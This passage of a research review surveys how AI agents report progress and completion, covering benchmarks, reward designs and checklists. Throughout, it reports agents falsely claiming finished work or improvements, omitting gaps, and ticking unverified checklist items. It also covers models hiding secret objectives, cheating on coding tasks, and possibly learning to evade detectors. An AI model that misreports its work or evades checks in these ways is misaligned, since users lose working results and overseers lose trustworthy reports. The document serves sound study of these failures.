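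The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because most steps come before the end of a task, so always answering "not done" would have scored 92.8%. The model recognised 81.0% of the steps where the task was done, which puts its balanced accuracy at roughly 90%.

Bishop and colleagues also used the estimates to choose the agent's actions and decide when it should stop. The simplest version of the agent then accomplished 45.9% of tasks, up from 28.1%, and stopped too early on 16.3%, down from 68.9%.

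### Accuracy at each stage of a task

Wang and colleagues measured progress reports separately for each stage, using the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. They told the agent to end every message to the customer with a tag for one of four stages: gathering information, ready to act, work under way, or completed. "Under way" meant the agent or customer had changed something but the task was not done. To find the true stage, the researchers replayed the conversation up to each message in a fresh copy of the environment and read its state. The state is the same in the first two stages, so they accepted either tag before the first change.

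Of the eleven models that ran the full set of tasks, four tagged at most about 10% of their messages, while the other seven tagged at least 93%. The table shows how often five of those seven gave the correct stage.

| Model | Before acting | Work under way | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 90.6% | 5.8% | 88.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.4% | 11.5% | 87.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 42.3% | 67.5% |
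| GPT-6 Astra | 99.6% | 100.0% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.6% | 74.1% | 63.8% |

Claude Opus 5, which ran most of the tasks, was right on 94.7% of messages during the work and 63.6% after completion. The newer models therefore do much better in the middle of a task and worse at the end. Model generation may not be the only cause, since the runs also differed in reasoning settings and in the model that played the customer.

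The figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra exclude penalties for a formatting fault. GPT-6 Astra wrapped every reply in JSON, which the tag reader didn't accept, so its strict score was 0% at every stage. A harness using the same reader would have received no usable reports from the model.

Most mid-task errors understated progress. Among the five models that did worst mid-task, 82–90% of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already left, and the rest claimed completion too early. The errors also persisted within a run. In two-thirds of GPT-4.1's runs with at least two mid-task messages, every such message named the wrong stage. An untested explanation is that the model took "ready to act" to mean it was about to take the next step, although the instructions said to use that tag only before anything had changed.

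When GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 gave a wrong tag after a task was complete, the tag always named an earlier stage. Some of these tags may reflect a different idea of "completed". The benchmark counts a task as complete once the system is in the right state, whereas a careful employee might wait for the customer to confirm. In 20 of the tasks, the agent is supposed to transfer the customer to a human, and GPT-6 Astra never marked such a task as completed after the transfer (0 of 18 messages). On the other tasks, it never marked the task as completed before the customer had confirmed that the problem was solved (0 of 42). Wang and colleagues identified confirmations by keywords and don't claim that caution caused the errors.

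### StageIF and its four kinds of failure

In a natural conversation, the agent may never write a message at the moment a researcher wants to test. Wang and colleagues therefore built StageIF, a set of 12 scripted tasks in scheduling and customer support. They wrote the conversation up to each test point, including the agent's earlier turns, so a model's mistakes couldn't affect later tests. Each task has four points where a report is due and one where the agent should call a tool without reporting. A program determines the correct response before anyone reads the model's answer.

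In a typical task, the user asks the agent to move a meeting to Friday and then notify the participants. The agent has moved the meeting but not sent the notifications, so it should tell the user what comes next and tag the task as under way. It can fail in four ways:

| Failure | What the agent does | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call in place of a report | Sends the notifications without a message to the user | The work advances, but the user hears nothing between the two steps |
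| Missing report | Says it will notify the participants next, but adds no tag | The user can follow the work, but the harness can't |
| Malformed report | Names the right stage but leaves the tag unclosed | The harness can't read a correct judgment |
| Wrong value | Tags the task as completed | The harness may stop before anyone has notified the participants |

A single accuracy figure would hide these differences, and the failures need different fixes. For instance, a reminder might get the agent to add a missing tag, but it gives the agent no new information about which stage is correct.

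Six of the seven models in the main test reported correctly more often once the task was finished than before, by 29 to 89 percentage points. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B reported correctly 97.9% of the time at the end, but only 1.2% of the time when it was ready to act and 2.9% after the first step. GPT-5.5 was the exception. It reported correctly 54.4% of the time at the end, with no clear difference overall from the earlier stages.

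Missing reports and tool calls accounted for much of the decline. In StageIF, wrong values made up 13.6% of responses after the first step and less than 2% at the other stages, but in τ²-bench they caused most of the mid-task errors. Claude Opus 5 reported completion correctly 98.8% of the time in StageIF, so its under-reporting in τ²-bench isn't a fixed trait.

A tool call in place of a report may not always be a failure, because the user in the example did ask the agent to send the notifications. Without the reporting instructions, two of nine models still called a tool at almost half of the points where the script expected a message. Adding the instructions made these two call tools even more often but had no clear effect on six of the others. The StageIF scores therefore partly measure a tendency to keep working instead of reporting, which matters only if the user or the harness needs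 updates from the agent between steps.

### Attempts to fix the reports

Wang and colleagues tried several changes to the prompt and settings, and none generally closed the gap between the earlier stages and the end:

- Telling the model the true stage barely helped. For the six models with a clear gap, the most optimistic estimate of the benefit was a sixth of the gap.
- A reminder at the end of the conversation cut missing reports from 25.4% to 16.6% at the two points where the agent could act. Tool calls in place of reports stayed at about half of all responses.
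- Turning on reasoning in four models changed their accuracy before completion by between −12.5 and +7.5 points, while their gaps were 52 to 88 points.

The models complied 99.0% of the time with a similar instruction that applied only once, which was to add a marker to the final reply. By comparison, they added the stage tag correctly at 57.4% of the points where it was due.

The researchers also asked about the stage in a separate request. On tasks where the agent was still gathering information, the answer was right 98.1% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because "gathering information" was the correct answer every time. In 820 cases from another set of tasks, models had already reported completion while work was still under way. When asked again, they repeated the false claim every time. Greenblatt had found that agents typically admit unfinished work when asked, so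 a follow-up question may help with only some false reports.

After the first of two steps, the researchers removed the tool needed for the second and added a note that another system would handle it. The task was still unfinished, but the share of responses that falsely reported completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine models. Part of the increase came from models writing more reports of any kind, since the share of responses with a report rose from 30.7% to 75.8%.

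A model may have taken "completed" to mean that it had nothing left to do, not that the user's task was finished. In a follow-up with eight models, removing the tool and reassigning the step each increased false completion reports. Removing the tool also slightly increased correct reports in most models, because they wrote more reports when they couldn't act. Developers who split a task among agents should therefore say whether "completed" refers to one agent's share or to the whole task.

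### What under-reporting costs

Agents can cause harm by under-reporting what they have completed, as well as by falsely claiming completion, which can leave a user with broken work. Under-reporting can prompt needless repairs and waste computing power, and an agent that keeps working on a finished part may damage it.

In *Done, But Not Sure*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured under-reporting in agents that move through simulated houses and see only a camera image. Their benchmark, VIGIL, has 1,000 episodes with goals such as turning on a lamp. The agent gets no signal that an action worked and must end each episode with a report. One score records whether the agent met the goal, and a second also requires a correct report.

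Doubao-Seed-1.8 and InternVL3.5-38B met the goal about equally often, in 40.4% and 39.9% of episodes. When a correct report was also required, their scores were 37.1% and 17.4%. In 201 of the 399 episodes where InternVL3.5-38B met the goal, it never reported and used up its remaining steps, mostly by moving around the house.

An agent can report poorly even when the difference between its two scores is small. Claude Sonnet 4's scores differed by only 4.1 points, but it made a false report in 69.9% of episodes. An agent that nearly always claims success will rarely fail to report a real success, so Chen and colleagues count false reports and missing reports separately.

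Missing reports also ended tasks early in another experiment by Wang and colleagues. Eight models worked through two-step tasks in a harness that stopped whenever a message lacked a stage tag or was tagged "completed". Missing tags ended 22.7% of the runs, and premature claims of completion ended 1.6%. Most of the missing-tag endings came from two models. Overall, the agents finished 40.8% of their tasks, compared with 53.8% in a harness that didn't use tags. The second harness also left out the reporting instructions, so the stopping rule may not explain the whole difference.

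How cautious an agent should be depends on the relative cost of the two errors. Suppose a false completion claim costs F, an unreported completion costs U, and the agent believes with probability p that the task is complete. Claiming completion has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and not claiming it has an expected cost of pU. The claim is the better choice when

p > F/(F + U).

If falsely claiming completion is nine times as bad as failing to report finished work, the agent should claim completion only when it is more than 90% sure. Some of the under-reporting by newer models could be sensible under that weighting, but we can't tell from a tag, as we could from a stated probability.

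### Loops that mistake activity for progress

Some agents have no final requirement to meet and just try to improve something over many cycles. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each edit, a simulation of the site's visitors counted how many would sign up, but the agent had no access to it. An evaluator then accepted the edit or restored the previous version.

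The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles. In 56% of them, sign-ups had stayed the same or fallen. Park and Choi compared three kinds of evaluator, each in three runs of six cycles, starting from an average of 33.3 sign-ups:

| Evaluator | Harmful or useless edits accepted | Improvements rejected | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 100% | 0% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model acting as judge | 40% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
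| The measured number of sign-ups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The zeros in the last row follow from the rule of accepting an edit only if sign-ups rose. The judge's errors are more informative because it saw the complete files, every change and its own past verdicts. Many of its decisions followed standard advice on web design, but nothing in the files showed how these visitors would respond.

In one run, an agent edited a page six times and reported six improvements in a row, but its claims started out true and became false. The first three edits raised sign-ups from 33 to 104 by removing unnecessary steps and making the page clearer. The next three added features such as a customer testimonial and lowered sign-ups to 91.

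A second task was to meet five requirements that anyone could check in the files, such as an e-mail field and exactly three sign-up steps. Every edit the judge accepted met an additional requirement, but half of the edits accepted on the agent's own claim did not. A judge may therefore be enough when the evidence is in the files, whereas a goal such as "increase sign-ups" needs an outside measurement.

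This was a small pilot with one agent model. The measure was also imperfect, because it counted removing an e-mail verification step as an improvement even though the judge had objected that this would let in unverified sign-ups. Park and Choi designed the experiment after watching a real agent for six weeks and 61 cycles, during which the agent evaluated its own work and approved work that produced no measurable results.

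### What "percent complete" can mean

A progress percentage needs a unit. Counting items works when they are interchangeable, as in PushBench, but most tasks have requirements that take different amounts of effort. *What EVM Is*, a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, describes how large projects handle this through earned value management. Managers divide the work into well-defined tasks and express each in a common unit, usually labour hours or dollars, so that they can add up work as different as cabling and software design. They credit finished work at its planned cost and track the actual cost separately, because an agent that has used 90% of its budget may have completed far less than 90% of the work.

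Managers also need a rule for crediting items that are started but not finished. *Summary Of Measures Of Earned Value*, from CMS, the US agency that runs Medicare, lists several. Under the 0/100 rule, an item earns nothing until it is finished. Under the 50/50 rule, it earns half its value at the start and half at the end. Other rules weight milestones or rely on an estimate of how much is done.

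In the password reset example, suppose the seven met requirements represent 6 hours of work. Making the link work only once would take 2 hours, signing out other devices 8, and limiting requests 4, so the whole task is 20 hours of work. The agent has done three-quarters of the work on signing out other devices and hasn't started the other two.

| Rule | Calculation | Percent complete |
|---|---|---|
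| Count of requirements | 7 of 10 | 70% |
| Hours, 0/100 rule | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| Hours, 50/50 rule | (6 + 4) of 20 | 50% |
| Hours, credit for partial work | (6 + 6) of 20 | 60% |

All four figures are correct under their own rules, so an agent that reports "60%" should say which rule it used. The 0/100 rule is the easiest to check, because a verifier only has to decide whether each requirement is met. Credit for partial work best indicates the time remaining, here 8 hours, but it depends on the agent's estimate of an unfinished item. Wang and colleagues note that RePro, a method for training agents to state progress percentages, has no true percentage for each step when a task is judged only by its outcome.

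Weighting by effort also requires estimates of how long each part takes, and language models have been poor at estimating how long their own work takes. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) found that models' advance estimates were wrong by a factor of 5 to 10 on six multi-step agent tasks. Afterwards, GPT-4o estimated that ten-minute tasks had taken 30 seconds.

A percentage can still be accurate despite such errors. An agent that overestimates every part fivefold still gets the right ratio, so it only needs to judge the parts relative to each other. Models almost always correctly predicted which of two randomly chosen tasks would take longer, often because one took two to four times as long. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they did about as well as chance. In 11 of those pairs, the task that looked harder took less time, and GPT-5 was right about only two of them.

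These results suggest that an agent's own weights may be good enough when requirements differ greatly in effort, but not when the difference is small or a requirement looks easier or harder than it is. Garikaparthi tested models that are now more than a year old. The tests timed the models' own work, so the results may not apply to estimates of human labour. A user who sets the weights before the work starts doesn't have to rely on the agent's, and can calculate the percentage from a per-requirement report using whichever rule suits the decision.

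## Training agents to report partial completion accurately

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning can reward it for an accurate report as well as for the work. The simplest combined reward for a run is

R = T + λS,

where T is the task score, S is the report score and λ is the weight of the report. Developers have to decide which parts of a run each score should reinforce, and they have to stop the agent from raising S with a report that is no use to anyone.

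### One reward or two

Suppose the reward is T + λS, where T is the share of requirements met and S is minus the mean Brier score. One run of the password reset task meets nine of the ten requirements but reports all ten as met. Another meets seven and reports on all ten correctly. The first run scores 0.9 − 0.1λ and the second scores 0.7, so the first scores higher unless λ is above 2. A weight that high isn't safe, because any λ above 1 can reward an agent for failing on purpose to make its forecast come true. A training algorithm that compares these two runs will therefore reinforce the first, including its false report that the unmet requirement was met.

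The error averages out over many runs because, for any given piece of work, an honest report scores higher than a false one, while the task score is the same for both. The task score therefore only adds noise to the training of the report. Developers can remove this noise by using T to reinforce the work and S to reinforce the report, ideally by sampling several reports on the same finished work and comparing them. This also removes the incentive to fail on purpose, since S no longer reinforces the work.

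The drawback of rewarding the work and the report separately is that the agent has less incentive to check its work. An agent that is 60% sure the reset link expires after an hour expects a Brier penalty of 0.24 on that requirement, and a conclusive test would reduce the penalty to zero. Under the combined reward, this reduction reinforces the decision to run the test. With separate rewards, the test counts as part of the work, so it earns credit only if it leads to a repair.

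The experiment that comes closest to testing this choice is RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), in which Damani and colleagues used a combined reward with λ = 1. The model answers a question and states its confidence. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. For comparison, they trained the same model on correctness alone, then trained a second model to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

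| Training | Correct answers | Brier score | Brier score on six unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The combined reward reduced accuracy almost not at all, and it produced more reliable confidence estimates on unfamiliar questions. When the researchers trained on mathematics instead, the separate model did slightly better on mathematics problems (0.15 against 0.17) but again did worse elsewhere. Prompting improved confidence estimates much less than training did. Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its Brier score only from 0.37 to 0.35.

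The RLCR experiments leave open how well the method would work on tasks with many requirements. The models gave one answer and one confidence per question and used no tools, whereas an agent would have to state ten probabilities about work that took hours. Those probabilities would also have to be consistent with each other. Even after RLCR, the models sometimes gave high confidence to several answers when only one could be right. An agent with the same weakness might give a 40% chance that the reset link works only once and a 90% chance that every requirement is met.

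### When a false "met" pays

Many graders score "met" or "unmet" labels rather than probabilities. Suppose an agent knows that a requirement is unmet. A false "met" scores 1 if nobody detects it and −1 if somebody does, while an honest "unmet" scores 0.2. If the chance of detection is d, the false claim scores (1 − d) − d = 1 − 2d on average, which is more than 0.2 when d is below 40%.

In general, if an undetected false claim earns g, a detected one loses L and an admission earns a, the false claim pays when

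d < (g − a)/(g + L).

| Undetected false "met" | Detected false "met" | Admission | False claims pay when detection is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.2 | 40% |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 25% |
| 1 | −3 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 1 | −9 | 0.2 | 8% |

The grader in the first row, which merely withholds credit when it finds a false claim, has to catch four in five false claims.

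Developers can lower the required detection rate by rewarding admissions more or by raising the penalty, but both have drawbacks. If an honestly reported success earns 1 and an admission earns 0.5, meeting the requirement earns only 0.5 more than admitting failure, so the agent has less reason to attempt anything difficult. With a heavy penalty, honest agents also lose a lot when the detector wrongly flags a true claim. If the detector flags a share f of true claims and the penalty is L, a true "met" earns 1 − f(1 + L) on average.

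Yang and colleagues provide realistic values for both kinds of error. With their one-line request, GPT-6 Astra caught 60% of unfaithful claims and flagged about 4% of faithful ones. Their own tool, FaithDetector, gives the same model guidance based on the errors they had found in real reports. FaithDetector caught 87% of unfaithful claims and flagged about 2% of faithful ones. With a penalty of 9, a true "met" would earn 0.58 on average under the one-line request and 0.78 under FaithDetector.

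Detection of 60% is above the 40% threshold, so it should deter claims that the agent knows to be false, but it is less effective against claims the agent merely doubts. If the detection rate is d, an agent that believes a requirement is met with probability p expects a reward of 1 − 2d(1 − p) for marking it "met". Suppose an "unmet" mark always earns 0.2. With d at 60%, "met" has the higher expected reward whenever p is above one third, so the agent would mark some requirements "met" that it thinks are probably unmet. Even with perfect detection, it would mark a requirement "met" whenever p was above 60%.

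An average detection rate can also hide gaps where training will reinforce false claims. Suppose tests catch 90% of false claims about half the requirements, and a judge catches 30% of those about the other half. The average is 60%, but an agent that makes false claims about the second half will still get more reward than one that doesn't. Yang and colleagues also warn that training against an imperfect detector may teach agents to evade it. They measured FaithDetector on reports by agents that had never trained against it, so its 87% may not hold once the detector is part of the reward.

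### Over-hedging and omission

If a reward penalizes only false claims, an agent is safest making no claims. It can write that it has "made changes to the password reset" and that the user should test everything, and no detector will find a false statement. It can also list the seven requirements it met and leave out the three it didn't.

Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference between correcting a report and weakening it. In one session, an agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had added only the supporting import. A faithful correction would still list the six completed places and mark the other as incomplete. Withdrawing the whole claim would also avoid the error, but the user would no longer know which tooltips the agent had added.

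They propose testing this by keeping the work and its records fixed and comparing an overstated report, a faithful one and an over-hedged one. The task score should be the same for all three, but the report score should differ between them. The table applies the test to the password reset, where seven of ten requirements are met. The over-hedged report gives no verdict on any requirement. The last column adds a fourth report, which marks the seven met requirements correctly and omits the other three. A missing verdict counts as "not checked" under the quiz rule, where a wrong mark loses 3 points, and as a probability of 0.5 under the Brier score.

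| Scoring rule | Overstated | Faithful | Over-hedged | Gaps omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for each false "met" | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiz rule (higher is better) | −2 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Mean Brier score (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.075 |

The first rule fails the test because three of the reports tie for the best score. The other two rules rank the faithful report first, but they are still lenient toward the report that omits the gaps, since its reader may well assume that the whole task is done. A stricter evaluator would count every missing mark as "met", which would give that report the same score as the overstated one.

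The test also checks the task grader. If the task score changes with the wording of the report, the grader is rewarding the wording. Yang and colleagues describe such a case in Qwen-AgentWorld, where a model trained to simulate an agent's environment learned to add assurances of success to the tool results it predicted. Judges gave the model higher scores, although its predictions were no more accurate.

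### How much an admission should earn

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments with small models show what happens during training when these payoffs are wrong. Their models received a reward of b for an unchecked "correct" verdict and r for a "buggy" verdict with a confirmed failing input, which they could find with probability p. Honest verdicts survived when pr was greater than b. The same comparison applies to completion reports if agents must support each admission with evidence, such as a failing test. Suppose a false "met" gains 1 if graders miss it and loses 1 if they catch it. If they catch 30% of false claims, each one is worth 0.4 on average. For an agent that can demonstrate a real gap 70% of the time, the reward for a confirmed admission would then have to exceed 0.57 to make admitting the gap worth more than hiding it.

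This comparison leaves out the pull from programs that really are correct, since rewarding "correct" on those also makes the model say it about buggy ones. Bottman and Oblomkov call the strength of this pull κ. They derive that a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

pr/b > 1 + κ,

where p is the current success rate, weighted toward the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The pull is strong at first and fades as the model settles on its answers for correct programs. Runs with pr/b between 1 and 1 + κ should therefore become less honest before they recover. On a logic task with pr/b at 1.07 or 1.25, honest verdicts fell from 99% to 84–94% and then climbed back to 94–98%. Two code models trained at 1.25 fell almost to zero and were still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped early could easily conclude that the reward had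 failed.

Too large a reward causes the opposite error. Before training, the two code models recognised 80% and 74% of correct programs as correct. With pr/b at 2, they did about as well after 100 steps. At 3, they recognised only 45% and 52%, after falling as low as 13% and 30% during training. An agent trained at this ratio would report gaps in finished work. In these models, the ratio at which honesty improves from the start is almost the same as the ratio at which false alarms begin, so developers would have very little room to set the ratio between them.

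Lowering the payoff during training works better than keeping it fixed. Bottman and Oblomkov first trained a model with a generous payoff, rewarding only verdicts with valid evidence, until its success rate had risen from 66% to 77%. They then lowered the payoff to a level at which the untrained model would have had a pr/b of 0.92. In three runs, the share of honest verdicts never fell below 67% and ended at 78–82%. In models trained at the lower payoff from the start, it fell to 4–15% and ended at 20–47%. Their rule is to lower the payoff only once pr/b, calculated with the model's current success rate, is above 1 at the new level.

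These models gave one verdict at a time, and many of the results come from only one to three runs. In a report with ten verdicts, the verdicts might influence each other more strongly because the model writes them all together, but nobody has measured this.

### RePro and estimates made in hindsight

In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training*, Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reward progress estimates that agents make while they work. Their method, RePro, developed from a pilot on WebShop, a simulated online shop where an agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. Before each action, the agent wrote down its estimated progress as a percentage and gave a short reason. The table shows the share of 256 shopping tasks that each model completed.

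| Condition | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No progress estimates | 57.4% | 42.8% |
| Estimates on request | 53.5% | 36.3% |
| Estimates guided by examples labelled in hindsight | 59.6% | 47.3% |
| The same examples with random percentages and invented reasons | 57.8% | 45.3% |

Asking agents to estimate their progress without showing them examples lowered success by an average of 5.2 percentage points. One agent put its progress at 80% because it mistook a colour the shop listed as available for one it had already selected. When given examples of other runs labelled with progress percentages, the same model at the same point described the colour as available and estimated 45%. An early mistake about progress can affect everything the agent does next. The examples raised success by 3.3 points on average, but examples with random percentages also helped a little, so part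 of the gain came just from seeing other runs.

RePro trains the agent to estimate its progress both live and in hindsight. The agent states a live estimate at each step. After the run, it receives its actions, live estimates and the final outcome, and writes a new estimate for every step. The prompt specifies that the first value should be near 0, that a successful run should end near 100, and that the values should generally not fall. Before reinforcement learning, RePro fine-tunes the agent on successful runs with hindsight estimates written by another model, DeepSeek-V4.

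The reward adds five terms to the normal reward for completing the task. The last column shows their values for a successful four-step purchase with live estimates of 10, 35, 70 and 90%, assuming hindsight estimates of 0, 40, 80 and 100%.

| Term | How the agent earns it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.1 × the rise in the hindsight estimate from each step to the next | 0.10 |
| Agreement | 0.2 × the average of 1 minus the gap between live and hindsight estimates | 0.18 |
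| Correlation | 0.3 × the correlation between the two series | 0.30 |
| Format | 0.1 for a readable hindsight report, −0.1 otherwise | 0.10 |
| End points | −0.2 × (the first live estimate + the distance of the last one from 100%, if the run succeeded) | −0.04 |

The total is 0.64 and cannot exceed 0.7. The reward for a successful purchase is at least 9, so the agent has little reason to sacrifice the task for a better-looking series of estimates. The progress term sums to a tenth of the difference between the last and first hindsight estimates, however the agent spreads the increases across steps, so it mainly affects which steps get the credit.

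RePro clearly improved task success. Ma and colleagues compared it with a baseline that used the same reinforcement learning and a prompt for progress estimates, but not the extra rewards or the initial fine-tuning. For models with 1.5 billion, 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, average success on WebShop rose from 67.2% to 76.1%, from 68.2% to 79.7%, and from 74.7% to 80.5%, respectively. Success also rose on simulated household tasks and a box-pushing puzzle. The initial fine-tuning explains only some of the improvement. When the researchers kept it but dropped the hindsight rewards, the best WebShop results were 5 to 7 points lower than RePro's.

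It is much less clear that the estimates became accurate. The agreement and correlation terms compare two sets of statements by the same agent, and no verifier checks which requirements it has met. In one failed run, the estimate reached 100% as the agent bought a Henley T-shirt for a user who wanted a dress shirt. Ma and colleagues found that estimates differed between successful and failed runs by 6 to 32 points with RePro, depending on the model, and by less than 2 points with the baseline. This comparison can't show whether live estimates improved, because the RePro figures are for hindsight estimates, which the agent made knowing the outcome, and the baseline figures are for live ones.

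For tasks with verifiable requirements, developers could replace the agent's hindsight estimates with test results. In the password reset example, a verifier could run all ten checks after each step and use the share that passes as the target. This would take more computing, but the agent would then earn the agreement reward for reporting its progress accurately rather than for matching its own estimates.

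### Teaching a model to admit its own mistakes

Another approach is to fine-tune a model on examples of honest admissions, in the hope that the habit carries over to larger tasks. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) call this self-report fine-tuning. In *Spilling the Beans* (ICLR 2026), they tried it on GPT-4.1 with only 770 short conversations. In half of them, the model answers a school-level question correctly, and in the other half it answers falsely. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.

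The researchers tested the model on tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, with instructions that gave it a secret objective and told it to keep that objective confidential. In one task, it had to book flights for conference visitors and secretly use only American Airlines, even though other airlines were much cheaper. When asked afterwards whether it had a hidden objective, the original model always denied it. The fine-tuned model nearly always admitted it and almost never confessed to an objective it didn't have, which gave it an F1 score of 0.98, compared with 0 for the original model. It still pursued the secret objectives as successfully as it had before the training.

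This is encouraging for completion reports because a small amount of training on trivial mistakes affected reports about long tasks. But Li and colleagues point out that the model admitted what it had been told to do, whether or not it had succeeded. The agents achieved their secret objectives in 45–100% of runs, depending on the task. An agent can read its instructions at any time, but it may have to run a test to learn whether it has met a requirement. The study therefore doesn't show whether the method would help when an agent wrongly believes it has met a requirement.

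In a further experiment, the model learned to admit false answers that were already in the conversation, without learning to produce them itself, and most of the benefit disappeared. This suggests that training examples for completion reports should come from the agent's own unfinished work instead of another agent's transcripts.

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues used difficult questions that the model consistently got wrong. Training it to call its answers false, which was accurate but contradicted what it believed, removed most of the benefit. Training it to report its mistaken belief restored much of that benefit. Training on a verifier's verdicts could cause the same problem in a completion report. If an agent is sure that the reset link works only once, fine-tuning it to write "unmet" teaches it to contradict its own belief. Rewarding stated probabilities, which Li and colleagues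 did not test, may avoid this because an agent that doesn't know about the fault still does best by stating what it believes.

As a side effect, the fine-tuned model followed the developer's instructions over a conflicting user request 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues avoided changing the agent by having a fine-tuned copy answer questions about the original model's transcripts. The copy detected hidden objectives almost as well, but it recovered fewer details and was easier to mislead with a cover story.

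### Rewarding admissions on impossible tasks

Developers can also create impossible tasks and reward an agent for reporting that it could not complete them. These reports are easy to grade because any claim of completion is false. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI reported that training on infeasible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure had reduced false claims of the kind its o3 model made.

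OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models after this work. In OverclaimBench, where agents review large collections of files, the three GPT-5.6 models left 219 of their 300 reviews incomplete. They reported the gap in only 14 of those. They falsely reported a complete review in 48.4% and didn't mention the gap in another 45.2%, so 93.6% of the incomplete reviews were misleading.

This doesn't prove that the training had no effect. OverclaimBench doesn't include a version of GPT-5.6 without the training, so we can't rule out that false claims would have been even more common without it. Infeasible tasks also usually involve an obstacle, such as a broken tool, whereas nothing in OverclaimBench alerts an agent to a file it hasn't opened. A model could learn to report obstacles without learning to check its work against the request.

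Training an agent only on impossible tasks might also teach it to report failure whatever it had done. When Bottman and Oblomkov trained a code model only on buggy programs, it labeled every correct program buggy within 30 steps. The same training therefore needs to include feasible tasks.

Smyth and colleagues doubt that any narrow correction will be enough, because they think models are under pressure throughout their later training to appear to have finished their tasks. They cite MacDiarmid and others (2025), who studied models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. Standard safety training removed the resulting misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not when the models worked as agents.

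### Rewarding accuracy on each requirement

The most direct approach would be to verify every requirement and reward the agent for each accurate mark or probability. A limited search of preprints in December 2026 found no experiment that did this. The search did not cover research on how models assess their own work against rubrics or lists of constraints, so a relevant experiment may exist.

Each existing method covers part of this training. RLCR rewards accurate probabilities, but only one per question. RePro handles long tasks, but the agent sets its own targets. Bottman and Oblomkov check the evidence for an admission, but only for a single verdict. Combining these methods would be fairly simple on coding tasks that already have a test for each requirement. After each run, the agent would state a probability for every requirement, and the tests would determine both T and S.

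Yang and colleagues say that nobody has tested whether feedback on individual claims makes reports more faithful without reducing progress on the task. Such an experiment would have to measure the quality of the work as well as the reports, since an agent can report more accurately by attempting less.

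## Checklists and completion checks while the agent works

Developers can also deal with false completion claims before the run ends. They can have the agent fill in a checklist, let only a verifier fill it in, or add a completion gate, which is software that blocks a completion claim while any item is open. The table shows what would happen under each if the agent in the password reset example said "done" with requirements 5, 8 and 9 unmet.

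| Device | Who changes a mark | What happens when the agent says "done" |
|---|---|---|
| Self-updated checklist | The agent | The run ends. The user sees whatever the agent ticked, possibly including the three unmet requirements. |
| Verifier-updated checklist | A program that runs the tests | The run ends. The user sees "done" next to three open items. |
| Completion gate | A program that runs the tests | The run continues, and the agent gets a message that the task is unfinished. |

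### Checklists that the agent fills in

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (November 2025) deals with jobs that take hours or days, too long for one context window. Each new session starts with no memory of the last, so it needs a written record of what already works. According to the summary in ZenML's *LLMOps database*, an initialiser agent first expands the user's request into a file of specific, testable features. It wrote more than 200 for a copy of the claude.ai website. Each entry has a description, test steps and a field called "passes", which starts as false. Another summary, also titled *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, gives the example of a "new chat" button that should open a fresh conversation.

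Every later session follows the same routine, as Seven Mental, a set of Chinese-language notes, describes it:

1. The coding agent reads the progress log and the history of code changes.
2. It picks one feature and builds it.
3. It tests the feature from start to finish in a browser.
4. If the test succeeds, it changes "passes" to true, saves the code and updates the log.

The agent may change only the "passes" field and may not delete or edit the test descriptions. ZenML notes that the model was less likely to tamper with entries in JSON, a structured data format, than in ordinary text lists. The restriction therefore seems to depend on the model following instructions.

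Starting every item at false protects against forgetting. If the agent never gets to a feature, the entry stays false and the agent can see it in the next session, whereas a report written from memory might leave it out. Starting at false does not protect against wrongly marking an item true, because the agent that did the work also decides whether it passed. Agents often marked features as complete after testing small pieces of code, even though the features failed in the user interface.

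Two of the real coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied show how this happens. In the first, a user wanted a drop-down list for choosing a domain. The agent changed one form, the program built without errors, and the agent reported that all changes were in place, but the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used plain text boxes. In the second, an agent ran a code checker but kept only the line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent then reported "All clean". The line confirmed only that the checker had run, and a later check found a formatting error.

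A correct tick can also become outdated. Suppose the agent confirms that the reset link expires after an hour, ticks requirement 4, and then rewrites the link code so that each link works only once. If the rewrite breaks the expiry, requirement 4 stays ticked even though it is no longer met. A verifier that reran all ten tests after every change would reopen the item.

In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) have a web-navigation agent update its checklist before each action. Gemini 2.5 Pro divides the task into subgoals, then reviews its screenshots and past actions to decide which subgoals it has completed. It records the result as a vector such as (1, 1, 0, 0), which becomes part of the prompt for the next action. This raised Gemini's success rate by about 10 percentage points on WebArena-Lite, a set of web tasks.

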